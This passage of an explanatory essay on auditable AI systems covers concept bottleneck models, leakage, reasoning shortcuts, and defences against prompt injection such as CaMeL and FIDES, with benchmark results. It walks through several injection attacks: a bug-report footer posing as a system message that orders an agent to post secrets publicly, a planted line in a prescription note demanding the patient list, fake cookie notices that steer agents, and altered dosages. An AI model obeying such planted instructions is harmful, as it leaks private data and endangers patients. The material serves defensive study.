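where *x* is the image, *g* is the network that outputs the concepts, and *f* is the predictor. In the pharmacy, the camera network plays the part of *g* and the release rule plays the part of *f*. The main difference is that engineers wrote the release rule by hand, whereas *f* usually learns its rule from data.

Koh and colleagues tested the model on two tasks. In one, it graded arthritis in 36,369 knee X-rays on a scale from 0 to 3, based on ten concepts that radiologists already use. In the other, it identified the birds in 11,788 photographs, choosing from 200 species based on 112 attributes such as wing colour. People had labelled the training images with the correct concepts.

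| Model | Typical error in arthritis grade | Birds misidentified |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, no concepts | 0.44 | 17.5% |
| Bottleneck, both parts trained together | 0.42 | 19.9% |
| Bottleneck, parts trained separately | 0.44 | 24.0% |

The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy on the X-rays, and reduced it by between 2 and 7 percentage points on the birds. It also let people correct the model's predicted concepts. When Koh and colleagues replaced two of the ten concepts with the radiologists' values, the typical error in the arthritis grade fell from more than 0.4 to about 0.3.

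A correction of this kind resembles the auditor's changed answer and has a similar limit. Koh and colleagues stress that the correction shows how the model would respond to a different concept value, not what would happen if the concept changed in the patient. For example, a model may use swelling to predict arthritis even if making a knee swell would not cause arthritis.

Koh and colleagues also gave each species its own type of background during training and shuffled the backgrounds for the test. The ordinary network then misidentified 63% of the birds, and the bottleneck models about 48%. They explain that many species share each attribute, so the bottleneck models see it against many backgrounds during training.

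In a less encouraging result from the same study, replacing the model's predicted concepts with the true ones made its arthritis grades slightly worse when training had put too little weight on getting the concepts right. The predictor had been using information in the concept scores other than the concepts themselves.

### Scores that carry more than their names

Concept bottleneck models often pass on a graded score instead of a yes or a no. In *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) use a simple example to illustrate the problem: a task in which the right answer is "yes" if at least one of two concepts is present. Suppose each concept is present half the time, independently of the other, and a network has learnt to score the first concept as follows.

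| First concept | Second concept | Score for the first concept | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | Absent | 0.1 | No |
| Absent | Present | 0.4 | Yes |
| Present | Absent or present | 0.9 | Yes |

If people read any score above 0.5 as "present", the network is always right about the first concept. But the score also reveals the final answer, because only 0.1 goes with "no", so the predictor can ignore the second concept. If a person sees a score of 0.4, knows that the first concept is absent, and corrects the score to 0, the predictor will wrongly answer "no".

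Researchers call this *information leakage*. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) investigated it using the same X-rays and birds as Koh and colleagues. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) summarises the finding that a network can score a concept accurately while relying on features that do not belong to that concept.

Parisini and colleagues measure leakage by comparing the predicted concept *ĉ* with the true concept *c*:

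leakage = max(0, [*I*(*ĉ*; *y*) − *I*(*c*; *y*)] / *H*(*y*)).

Here *y* is the correct final answer, *I* is mutual information and *H* is entropy. In the example, the answer is "yes" three times in four, so its entropy is about 0.81 bits. The true value of the first concept provides 0.31 of those bits and the score provides all 0.81, so the leakage is (0.81 − 0.31)/0.81, or about 0.62. A related measure covers the extra information that two predicted concepts carry about each other.

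Ordinary accuracy tests can miss leakage completely. Parisini and colleagues trained two models on computer-generated images of shapes, giving the concepts a tenth as much weight in one model as in the other. Both models got every concept and every final answer right. When the researchers replaced all the predicted concepts with the true ones, one model stayed perfect and the other's accuracy fell by 67 percentage points. Across eight data sets, the correlation between leakage and the accuracy lost in this test ranged from 0.49 to 0.84.

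Leakage also increased in 14 of 15 comparisons when the list of concepts left out something the task needed, and in 7 of 9 when the predictor was too simple for the task. The second result is a problem because people choose a simple predictor so that they can understand it. If the real rule is more complicated, training can push the complications into the concept scores, where nobody can see them.

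The surest remedy for leakage is to train the two parts separately and let the network pass on only a yes or a no for each concept. Parisini and colleagues note that such models have no leakage by construction. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) fairly calls this restriction an ad hoc limit on information, but the limit is useful to an auditor. The pharmacy's typed interface imposes much the same limit, since the core has no slot for a score. Separate training matters too, because if the hospital trained the camera network on whether orders turned out well, training could turn the code of a discontinued product into a signal for something else, even though each answer would still be a single code.

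Other designs instead represent each concept with a long list of numbers. Parisini and colleagues point out that when researchers trained such models on the birds with up to 90% of the concepts removed, accuracy stayed essentially the same, so the named concepts can't have been contributing much to it.

A low leakage score does not prove that a bottleneck works, either. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared four designs, whose average scores on the measure defined above were 0.052, 0.098, 0.108 and 0.002. The lowest-scoring design predicted the answer from the image rather than from its concepts, so the concepts did not need to carry any extra information. These figures come from a single training run per design. Leakage measures are also fairly new. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, tested theirs mainly on synthetic data and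 found that its stability depended on the classifier used to estimate the information.

Espinosa Zarlenga thinks the field has been wrong to treat all leakage as a defect. People can rarely list every concept a task needs, and a model restricted to an incomplete list performs badly. With only 22 bird attributes, a model without leakage identified 47.6% of the birds. A model that also passed on 500 unnamed numbers identified 73.3%, and corrections still improved its answers. Espinosa Zarlenga trained this model to keep using the concepts by penalising mistakes it made after receiving the true ones.

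For each species, Espinosa Zarlenga also compared the five inputs that each of the two models weighted most heavily. On average, 4.3 of the five were the same, nearly as many as for two copies of the model without leakage (4.5). Without the special training, the overlap was 2.0.

This argument works well for a birdwatcher, who loses nothing by getting a partial explanation along with a better answer, but it is much weaker for an auditor. Five similar inputs do not explain the extra 26 percentage points of accuracy, which must come largely from the unnamed numbers. If the camera network sent the pharmacy core 500 such numbers, the transcript would record them all. The auditor could still replay every release, but could no longer say what the core had learnt about the packet or explain the rule to a pharmacist.

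### Right answers from wrong concepts

In a concept bottleneck model, people normally label the concepts in the training data. Some researchers try to avoid this labeling by writing the rule themselves and training the network to learn the concepts from examples of final answers. In DeepProbLog, a logic programming system, a program can call a network as a *predicate*, a statement that is true or false of its arguments, such as "this image shows a 3". The network returns a probability for the statement, and the program combines the probabilities according to its rules.

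The standard example is the addition of two handwritten digits. The program contains the rule that the total is the sum of the two digits. It calculates the probability that the total is 1, for instance, as

P(first is 0) × P(second is 1) + P(first is 1) × P(second is 0).

Each training example contains two images and their correct total, but not the individual digits. Training adjusts the network until the program assigns high probabilities to the correct totals. Anyone can read the addition rule, and nobody disputes it.

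The network may still learn the wrong digits. *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) defines a *reasoning shortcut* as a case where a model fits the training answers as well as possible but its concepts do not match the true ones. *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024) uses a data set of only four sums: 0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1, 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 + 4 = 6. If the network must read every image as a digit from 0 to 4, it can get all four totals right in three ways.

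| Digit in the image | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct reading | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| One shortcut | 0 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Another shortcut | 0 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 2 |

These readings fit the training data equally well and differ only on new sums. For 1 + 3, the correct reading gives 4, while the shortcuts give 3 and 2.

This does happen in trained networks. *Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning* (2023) used the sums 0 + 6, 4 + 6, 2 + 8 and 4 + 8, and several training methods often produced a network that classified 0 as 5, 2 as 7, 6 as 1 and 8 as 3. The network still gave the correct total for 2 + 8, because 7 + 3 is also 10.

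More varied examples can solve the problem for addition. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (2023) shows that if the network reads each image separately, sums of a digit with itself are enough. The network can get a total of 6 for two 3s only if it reads a 3 as a 3. In other tasks, even complete data leaves shortcuts. *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a rule that answers "yes" when exactly one of two digits is a 1. A network that reads every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0 gets every answer right.

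Their more worrying example is a self-driving car that must stop for pedestrians and for red lights. A network that mistakes pedestrians for red lights will still stop every time, so its training answers don't reveal the mistake. If someone later adds a rule that lets the car cross red lights in an emergency, the car may drive at a pedestrian. The new rule is easy to read, and a person who checked it would probably approve it.

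The pharmacy's release rule has the same weakness. Suppose the hospital trained the language model and the camera network together, using only records of whether each packet fitted its note. The rule, which requires the two codes to match, would still give correct results if the 1,000 codes were reshuffled, as long as both networks used the same reshuffling. For example, both could return 417 for product 418, and the error would stay hidden until the core used the code for something else, such as choosing a bin.

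Bortolotti and colleagues say that the only general and certain way to prevent reasoning shortcuts is to label the concepts in the training data, which the method was meant to avoid. They also provide a program that counts the shortcuts in a task before anyone trains a network on it. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025) explains that better training methods may not be enough, because in many tasks the available answers do not contain enough information to determine the concepts. Work on partial remedies continues, and *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) still uses the four-sum task to illustrate the problem.

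Leakage and shortcuts both make the transcript less reliable, even though it remains complete. Leakage occurs when an answer contains more information than its name suggests, and a shortcut occurs when the name is wrong. An auditor cannot detect a shortcut from the code and transcript alone, because the core behaves exactly as it would if the names were right. The auditor also needs a sample of answers that people have checked against the real packets.

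### Whether readable methods can do more of the work

If networks cause these problems, one response is to rely on them less. Chlipala wants engineers to alternate between improving their models of the world and changing the world so that simpler models are enough. On the web, for example, programs once had to extract information from pages designed for people, which meant interpreting natural language and visual layout. Many services now offer a separate interface for programs, which requires no AI. Chlipala would also like some self-driving cars to run on routes more like subway tunnels than ordinary roads. Putting barcodes on the pharmacy's packets follows the same principle.

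Critics of this approach can point to AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program. People can follow its search through possible moves as a sequence of board positions. But the search depends on a neural network that estimates how promising each position is, and these estimates are the most important part of AlphaGo's reasoning. They come from training on a huge number of games, and nobody can explain how particular games led to a given estimate.

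Requiring an explanation may make this worse. A programmer could have AlphaGo display a few lines of play selected because they agree with the network's judgement. These lines might convince an observer, but refuting them would not change the move, because the move did not depend on them. Similarly, the hospital could add a slot for the language model to explain how it read each note. The transcript would be longer, but the explanations might have little to do with how the model chose the product code.

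Go is an especially difficult example for Chlipala because its environment is already very orderly. The board has 361 points, the rules fit on a page, and a program needs no vision or language to play. The strongest programs still use neural networks, so a legible environment doesn't guarantee that readable methods will perform best in it. But a Go player has to beat an opponent, while a hospital only has to dispense the right tablets. The hospital can simplify its task until a readable method, such as scanning barcodes, is good enough.

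In 2013, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit, described a common view in *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems* that systems built from logical rules were easier to inspect than statistical ones such as neural networks, but that statistical methods were more widely used. MIRI then questioned whether logical systems would still be easier to inspect at larger scales. A system with 200 logical rules may be easier to understand than a statistical model with 200 parts, but it is much less clear which is easier when each has 100,000. If a pharmacy core used 100,000 handwritten rules to recognise tablets, it would not need a camera network, but nobody could review the rules.

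MIRI suggested that people can at least query some statistical models about what they "believe" about a subject. A commenter on *Transparency in safety-critical systems*, the forum post announcing the article, replied that this assumes the model has a part that corresponds exactly to what people mean by the subject, and that people know which part it is. Reasoning shortcuts show that this assumption can easily fail.

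The same commenter would call a system transparent if people can write valid proofs about how it behaves. Another used quicksort, a common method of sorting lists, to illustrate why this is better than testing. Quicksort is fast on nearly every list, so a thousand random tests will probably find nothing wrong, but an attacker who knows how it works can construct a list that makes it extremely slow. A proof that covers every input would expose the problem. By this definition, the pharmacy core is transparent and the camera network mostly isn't.

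A third commenter argued that access to the code can make reviewers worse at their job, because comments and variable names suggest what each part is for, and reviewers then fail to test whether it does that. The warning applies well to the pharmacy, where a variable called "product" holds only what the camera network returned, but abandoning code review would be an overreaction.

Wyeth doubts that a readable core can stay readable if it learns. In *Glass box learners want to be black box*, a 2025 forum post labelled as intuitive speculation, Wyeth accepts that someone could write a fairly short algorithm for intelligence, but thinks it would look like noise after learning and modifying itself. Language models are already complex even though the procedure for training them is quite simple. Wyeth also cites a proof by Shane Legg that a predictor able to learn all sequences up to some level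 of complexity must itself be about that complex.

A commenter on the post illustrates the problem with the fact that tyres are usually black. Writing every such fact into the code would make it enormous, because the world is complicated. If programmers leave the facts out, the program has to learn them, and what it learns does not appear in the readable code.

Wyeth's argument doesn't apply to the pharmacy core because the core doesn't learn. It doesn't need to store what thousands of tablets look like, since the camera network does that. If the builders let the core adjust its own rules in response to the answers it received, the auditor could still recover its state at any moment from the code and the transcript, but that state could eventually be as hard to read as a neural network. Premise 3 is therefore much easier to satisfy for a core that applies fixed rules than for one that is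 supposed to be intelligent.

### When the opacity moves into the oracle

Limiting access removes opacity only if the core makes the decision itself, using answers that people can check. Otherwise, it mostly moves the opacity into a source. The number of permitted answers does not reliably indicate which has happened, as three possible questions to the camera network show.

| Question to the camera network | Permitted answers | What the auditor learns from the answer |
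|---|---|---|
| Which product is this? | 1,000 codes | What the network took the packet for |
| Does this packet match the order? | Yes or no | That the network found a match or a mismatch |
| Should the robot release this packet? | Yes or no | That the network approved or refused |

By the counting argument, the yes-or-no questions allow a tighter limit on what the core can learn, but the auditor also learns less from the answers. If the network confuses two products, a record of yes-or-no answers doesn't show which packets to recall. The question about release is worst for the auditor, because the network could base its answer on anything in the image, and the core no longer contains a rule worth reading. So a hospital that wants to limit what its core learns and also understand the core's decisions has to compromise.

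How a source found an answer matters less if the answer is easy to check, as in oracular programming. The camera network's product code is harder to check, since a pharmacist may not be able to tell two white tablets apart either.

If manufacturers stamp letters on their tablets, the hospital could use the camera network only to read the letters, and the core could look them up in a published table. The information that identifies each tablet would then be in the core, where anyone can inspect it. People still couldn't interpret the network's inner workings, but a pharmacist could check its answer against a stored photograph. The hospital would have to train the network on photographs with the letters labelled, because a network trained only to get the final product right could learn to output letters that don't match the ones on the tablet.

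## Information-flow control

*Information-flow control* lets an AI system read a source but restricts where the data may go. Software labels each piece of data, works out a label for anything derived from it, and checks the labels before any action that could leak the data or let it cause harm. For example, a hospital may want an AI assistant that reads whole prescription notes and passes the patient instructions in them to a nurse. A typed interface like the pharmacy core's would not allow this, because it passes on only a product code, a count and a flag.

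### How labels combine

A *confidentiality label* lists the people who may read a piece of data. An *integrity label* marks data as trusted or untrusted, depending on who could have written it. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) applies both kinds of label to AI agents, building on work that Dorothy Denning published in 1976.

Suppose that a doctor, a pharmacist and a nurse may read a prescription note, and that the doctor, the pharmacist and a laboratory technician may read a blood test. A message that draws on both may go only to people on both lists:

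{doctor, pharmacist, nurse} ∩ {doctor, pharmacist, technician} = {doctor, pharmacist}.

Integrity labels also combine conservatively. If the blood test is trusted but the note is not, the message is untrusted, because whoever wrote the note could have influenced the message. In general, derived data gets the *join* of its sources' labels, the least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as each of them.

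### Noninterference and taint tracking

Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer introduced the strictest standard for such systems, *noninterference*, in 1982. A system meets it if changing the protected inputs changes nothing that a given observer can see. Write *d*₁ ≈ *d*₂ when the observer cannot tell two sets of data apart. A program *P* is then noninterfering if

*d*₁ ≈ *d*₂ implies *P*(*d*₁) ≈ *P*(*d*₂).

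For confidentiality, secret inputs must not affect the program output that an outsider sees, so the outsider can't use that output to rule out any value of a secret. For integrity, untrusted inputs must not affect the system's important actions.

Most practical systems use *taint tracking* instead. The software marks data at its source and copies the mark to whatever it computes from that data. This catches secret data that is copied or used to compute an output, but it can miss secrets that affect only which steps a program takes. Suppose a pharmacy program orders product 610 from a supplier if a patient has HIV and product 611 otherwise. Simple taint tracking lets both orders through because neither contains the diagnosis. But a supplier who knows the program can infer the diagnosis from the order.

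Costa and colleagues prove that their version of taint tracking guarantees a weaker property called *explicit secrecy*. Let *g* be the combined effect of the steps that the program actually took. Explicit secrecy requires that

*d*₁ ≈ *d*₂ implies *g*(*d*₁) ≈ *g*(*d*₂).

Explicit secrecy holds the program's steps fixed when the secret changes, whereas under noninterference the steps may change too. If the patient has HIV, *g* is "order product 610", which has the same effect whatever the diagnosis, so the program satisfies explicit secrecy but still leaks the diagnosis. Costa and colleagues accept this because noninterference would nearly forbid an agent from writing anything public after reading anything secret. Their guarantee also does not cover timing and other side channels.

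Even the weaker rule is too strict for some legitimate work, such as sending a bill to a patient's insurer. *Declassification* deliberately relaxes a confidentiality label so that more people can read the data. *Endorsement* is the counterpart for integrity: somebody checks untrusted data and marks it as trusted. An attacker who could trigger a declassification would bypass the labels, so *robust declassification* permits one only when no untrusted data could have influenced the decision.

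Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives the example of an agent that posts messages to a group chat. The software allows a message if the agent was in a trusted context when it decided to send it, or if everyone in the chat is already allowed to read its contents. Otherwise, the software asks the user whether to send it and lists the people who would gain access.

### Prompt injection

A *prompt injection* is an instruction planted in data that a language model reads. According to *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), the programmer Simon Willison and others independently came up with the name in the summer of 2022.

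Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) describes an agent that sorts bug reports for a public software project. An attacker submits an ordinary report about a failed build and adds a footer that imitates a system message. In the footer, the attacker claims that a maintainer has approved access to the project's secrets, and tells the agent to read the file that holds them and post its contents as a public comment. The model receives the report and footer as one continuous string, and no syntax separates data from instructions. Training or warning a model to ignore such footers makes attacks less likely to work but does not rule them out.

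Like containment verification, information-flow control puts the check in ordinary software, so the check does not depend on the model detecting the attack. CaMeL and FIDES, two designs from 2025, do this in different ways.

### One prescription note through CaMeL

Suppose a pharmacist tells an assistant to process the next prescription note, queue the order for the robot, and send the patient's instructions to the ward nurse. The note orders 24 half-gram tablets of product 417, to be taken with food. Someone has added a line to the note telling any AI that reads it to send the hospital's patient list to an outside address. The assistant has tools to read notes and the patient list, queue orders, and send messages.

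Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues proposed CaMeL in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). It would handle the note as follows.

1. A planning model receives the pharmacist's request and a description of the tools, but not the note. It writes a complete program: fetch the note and call it *N*; ask a second model what *N* orders and call the answer *O*; ask that model for the patient's instructions and call them *I*; queue *O*; send *I* to the ward nurse.
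2. An interpreter, the software that runs the program, fetches *N* and records where it came from.
3. The second model, which is *quarantined*, reads *N* and supplies *O* and *I*. It has no tools, so if it obeys the planted line, the most it can do is return a bad answer. The interpreter records that *O* and *I* came from *N*.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks these records against the hospital's rules. The instructions may go to the nurse because the nurse may read the note and the pharmacist asked for them to go there.

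The patient list stays where it is because no line of the program reads it. This approach resembles Meijer's proposal for plans that name results before those results exist. The program may contain branches, and a value from the note can select a branch but cannot add one.

CaMeL's records are a form of *permission token*, which security researchers call a "capability". A permission token is traditionally an unforgeable right to use one resource, such as a single file. CaMeL attaches its tokens to pieces of data so that the interpreter can check what the program may do with each piece.

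### The same note through FIDES

Costa and colleagues' system, FIDES, does not need a complete plan at the start. Software called the planning loop consults the planning model again after every step. The loop also keeps a label for the model's *context*, which is everything the model has read so far.

1. The planning model reads the pharmacist's request, which is trusted, and asks for the next note.
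2. The note is untrusted, so showing it to the model would make the context untrusted too. The loop stores the text in a hidden variable and shows the model only the variable's name, *N*.
3. The planning model asks a quarantined model what *N* orders and what instructions it gives. The loop stores the answers as *O* and *I*, both with untrusted labels.
4. The planning model asks to queue *O* and to send *I* to the nurse. The loop checks the labels and makes both calls. The decision to make them is trusted, although their contents are not.

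The loop hides only the parts of a result that would make the context's label more restrictive. For instance, if the hospital's own system supplied the date on each note, the planning model could still read the date.

The planning model sometimes has to know what a note contains before it can choose the next step. Suppose the pharmacist also asks the assistant to call for help if a note contains an unclear abbreviation. The planning model can put a yes-or-no question to the quarantined model and reveal only the answer. FIDES adds the type of answer to its label, with types ordered by how much information they can carry:

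yes or no ⊑ one item from a fixed list ⊑ free text.

The hospital can then write a rule that allows a yes-or-no answer from an untrusted note, but not free text, to influence an important action. If the planning model reads the whole note instead, its context becomes untrusted, and the rules block important actions for the rest of the task unless a person approves them.

### What the AgentDojo tests found

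AgentDojo, a benchmark also led by Debenedetti, tests agents in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack accounts. Its 97 user tasks include booking hotels and paying bills. Each test pairs a user task with an attacker's goal planted in the data. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) explains that the benchmark uses the agent's tool calls and the final state of the accounts to determine whether an attack succeeded.

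Costa and colleagues compared FIDES with an ordinary agent and with an agent that had the same labels and rules as FIDES but no hidden variables. They measured the share of tasks each agent completed with OpenAI's o1 as the model and no attack under way.

| Setting | No defence | Labels and rules only | FIDES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 70.0% | 48.0% | 64.5% |
| Travel | 82.0% | 75.0% | 68.0% |
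| Banking | 96.2% | 37.5% | 56.2% |
| Slack | 87.6% | 17.1% | 54.3% |

With the four settings weighted equally, FIDES completed about 61% of tasks, compared with 84% for the undefended agent and 44% for labels and rules alone. With GPT-4o, an older model, FIDES completed 50%, partly because GPT-4o mixed up variable names or did not use the quarantined model when it should have. The gap between FIDES and the undefended agent should therefore narrow at least somewhat as models improve.

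In the attack tests, which used GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against the undefended agent and none against FIDES. AgentDojo's automatic scoring counted three successes against FIDES, but Costa and colleagues rejected them on inspection. The scoring can, for example, count a call that the rules have already blocked. When Costa and colleagues turned off the rules, 21 attacks succeeded, because FIDES's planning model could reveal untrusted text and then act on it. A simpler agent that could never reveal hidden text stopped every attack even without the rules, but it could not reliably do tasks that depend on the text's content.

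The result of zero depends on how Costa and colleagues labelled the data. They marked a field untrusted if any AgentDojo attack used it, so no attack could arrive through a trusted field. The test shows that the mechanism works when the labels are correct, but a hospital would have to label its data without a list of future attacks. The tested version also left out yes-or-no answers and other constrained formats, which most of the tasks did not need, so the test provides little evidence about how safe those answers are.

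*CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) later compared several defences, including CaMeL, on 15 freely downloadable models, most small enough to run on local hardware. The paper's own defence, also called CapLite, permits a message, payment or other change only if the user's request states the recipient, amount and other details that determine whom or what it affects.

| Measure | No defence | CaMeL | CapLite |
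|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed, no attack | 59.4% | 24.9% | 28.1% |
| Tasks completed under attack | 50.2% | 27.2% | 29.0% |
| Successful attacks out of 13,935 | 2,322 | 20 | 0 |
| Tokens per task | 28,000 | 93,700 | 17,100 |

CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks, and 17 of the 20 successful attacks involved one small model. But when there was no attack, it completed less than half as many tasks as the undefended agent. With 8 of the 15 models, more than 15% of attempts ended without a usable program, and with one of them 68% did. Within Google's Gemma 4 family, this failure rate fell from 22.9% for the smallest model to 3.3% for the largest, so the results probably understate what CaMeL can do with the large hosted models it was designed for. They are relevant to a hospital that wants to keep its notes private by running a small model on its own computers.

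Estimates of CaMeL's overhead vary widely. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that CaMeL with GPT-4o used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as an undefended agent on the median task. In *AttriGuard* (2026), CaMeL raised the average time per task from 11 to 165 seconds with Gemini 2.5 Flash, and from 14 to 105 seconds with Llama 3.3 70B. Developers of rival defences produced these figures and those in *CapLite*, so they had little reason to tune CaMeL carefully. Even so, a few extra cents per note would probably be less of a problem for a pharmacy than a two-minute wait.

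### Use in Microsoft's products

In May 2026, Microsoft added FIDES as an experimental feature to its Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents. Developers label each data source, and the framework carries the labels through later steps and checks them before each tool call. By default, it also hides untrusted text from the main model.

In the bug-report example, Microsoft turns that default off, so the main model reads the planted footer. The attack fails even if the model follows the footer's instructions. The model can open the file of secrets, but the contents are labeled private, which makes the context private too. When the agent then tries to post a public comment, the software blocks the call and asks the user.

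If a developer forgets to label a tool, it counts as trusted and public. This default is dangerous because the agent works normally and nobody gets a warning. Microsoft has asked developers whether unlabelled tools should count as untrusted instead. For a pharmacy they surely should, since a blocked order will prompt somebody to fix the label.

Labels can also be too simple. According to Microsoft, an experimental version of GitHub's connection for AI agents labels everything from public repositories as untrusted and everything from private ones as trusted. If an employee pasted an outsider's bug report into a private repository, any instruction planted in it would be labeled trusted.

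### Tasks whose next step depends on untrusted data

Costa and colleagues call a task *data-dependent* if no single sequence of tool calls and final reply would complete it whatever the data contains. Paying whatever bill is in a file is usually data-dependent, but forwarding three emails is not, because the agent can do it without reading them. About 43% of AgentDojo's banking and Slack tasks are data-dependent, compared with 5% of its office tasks.

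Many of FIDES's failures in banking were of this kind. The user asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, but reading the file made the context untrusted, so the rules blocked the payment. This is correct behaviour, because an attacker who tampered with the file could otherwise order payments, although it leaves the user's bill unpaid.

In one test, the user asked the agent to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. FIDES hid the transactions' untrusted descriptions but showed their amounts and dates. GPT-4o judged a large payment suspicious without reading its description and changed the password. The agent broke no rule, and AgentDojo counted the task as completed, although the agent had only guessed that the payment was suspicious.

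The problem is worse for agents that operate ordinary websites and programs by looking at the screen, because they normally decide where to click based on what they have just seen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) adapted CaMeL to such agents by having the planning model write branches in advance for whatever might appear, such as a login page or a cookie notice. Plans had about 40 branches on average, compared with fewer than four in AgentDojo. CaMeL used 1.88 times as many tokens as an undefended agent. The researchers also adapted FIDES, which used 29.6 times as many because it sends the whole history back to the planning model at every step.

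Foerster and colleagues, two of whom also worked on CaMeL, report that one small model completed 29.0% of 369 computer tasks with their defence and 24.4% without it. The 29.0% counts a task as done if any of three attempts succeeded. With one attempt per task, the figure falls to about 22%. Both figures with the defence include 30 tasks that the benchmark cannot grade and marks as successes by default. The defence is therefore workable for screen-based tasks, but the results do not show that it improves the model's performance.

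### Labels that spread, and people who must approve

Nobody can reliably tell which parts of its context a language model used, so the software has to treat every part as having influenced every answer. Once an agent reads an untrusted bug report, Microsoft's framework treats the rest of the run as untrusted unless someone removes the report from the context.

Confidentiality labels spread in the same way. Microsoft describes a user, Alex, who asks an agent to answer his email. Priya has sent him sales figures that Marco may not see, and Marco has asked about them. The agent's reply draws on both emails, so only Alex may read it:

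{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}.

This prevents a leak. But if Marco had only asked Alex to lunch, a reply written after the agent had read both emails would get the same label, and the agent could not send it without approval. Costa and colleagues mention that a system could find the messages that seem to have influenced an answer and have the model regenerate the answer from those alone. FIDES instead tries to keep restricted data out of the context, but GPT-4o sometimes undid this protection by accident. In one Slack task, it requested a list of channels it did not need, which made its context untrusted.

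When the rules block an action, the system usually asks a person to approve it. Microsoft acknowledges that frequent requests make people less vigilant. For example, a pharmacist who has approved forty harmless actions in a morning will probably approve the next one without reading it.

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) argues that information-flow control should reduce how often agents ask for approval. Many commercial agents already ask before every important action, but benchmarks give undefended agents full credit without counting those requests. An agent with labels has to ask only when it cannot show that an action follows the rules. On AgentDojo, a basic system of labels cut approvals by up to a third without reducing the number of tasks completed.

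Kolluri and colleagues also built a version of FIDES that gives the planning model the labels and rules, so that it can avoid plans that need approval. This cut approvals by up to nearly half and let the agent complete up to 9% more tasks without any approval. The agent can also ask the user to endorse data instead of approving each action based on it. If a harmless email contains ten tasks, the user endorses the email once and the agent does all ten.

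However, if the user overlooks a planted eleventh job, the endorsement covers that job too, whereas a separate request for it might have looked odd. Kolluri and colleagues counted approvals in tests without attacks and assumed that people would grant them, so their results show that people would see fewer requests, but not how well people would judge them.

### False data that obeys every rule

Suppose the attacker changes the prescription note to order 240 tablets instead of 24. The quarantined model extracts the number correctly, and the planning model queues the order as the pharmacist asked. The altered note hasn't hijacked the assistant or leaked a secret. Both CaMeL and FIDES let the order through unless the hospital's rules require the number to come from a trusted source.

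A constrained answer can also do serious harm. If the attacker's line causes the quarantined model to answer "no" to the assistant's question about unclear abbreviations, that one false bit keeps the pharmacist from checking the order.

Foerster and colleagues call a related attack *branch steering*. A plan for using a website might include a branch that closes any cookie notice. An attacker buys an advertisement that looks like a cookie notice, the model that reads the screen returns the advertisement's location, and the agent clicks through to the attacker's site, following only steps that the planning model wrote. Foerster and colleagues tried checking the screen against the page's underlying code, which caught the fake notice in simple banner advertisements but failed for a more flexible kind in which the attacker could also control the code. Other models used as checkers struggled to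 catch fake notices without also blocking legitimate pages.

CapLite is stricter, since an attacker can't change a number that has to come from the user's request. But the pharmacist would have to state the product and the count for every order, which leaves little reason to have an assistant read the note. If the details appear only in the note, CapLite asks the user to confirm them, which brings back the problem of approvals. Xu and colleagues counted every request for confirmation as a failed task, so a user willing to answer them would get more done with CapLite than their figures suggest. The pharmacy would do better to compare the order with a separate source, such as the doctor's entry in the patient's record.

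### How this differs from closing the source

If the hospital closes a source, nothing in it can reach any part of the system, so the protection does not depend on correct labels. With information-flow control, the quarantined model reads the whole note, including a diagnosis that the job may not require. Labels restrict who receives that information and which actions it can trigger, but they do not limit what the system learns. If the quarantined model kept a memory between notes, it could accumulate the medical histories of an entire ward, and one mislabelled tool might leak them.

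Labels help an auditor trace a mistake by showing which sources could have influenced an action. But because labels spread to everything a source might have affected, an untrusted label on an order doesn't establish that the note affected it. To find out whether it did, the auditor still needs the transcript and the note.

The two methods can work together. CaMeL keeps the note from the planning model and lets the quarantined model read it, while FIDES lets the planning model see anything from a single bit to the full text. Foerster and colleagues point out that dividing the work between two models can protect privacy, because a large commercial model can write the plan without seeing sensitive data while a smaller model on the user's own computer reads it. The hospital could use this arrangement for prescription notes, which the assistant has to read, and block access to any source that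 the job does not require.

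## Sandboxing

A hospital that closes a source still has to make sure it stays closed. Premise 4, that the list includes every source of information the core has, is a claim about a running computer. An ordinary computer gives a program access to files, a clock, a network and other programs, even if nobody has listed these sources. A *sandbox* is an isolated environment that limits what a program inside it can reach.

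The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses sandboxes to test AI agents. AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* describes a design in which the model runs outside the sandbox and the testing software sends the commands it requests into the sandbox. AISI classifies isolation by which tools the agent may use, how well the host machine is protected from it, and which outside systems it can reach over a network. A sandbox can be stricter about some of these than others.

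### The confinement problem

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) asks how a customer can run someone else's program on private data without letting it send the data to the program's owner. If the program does its job badly, the customer has the wrong output as evidence, but a leak usually leaves no sign.

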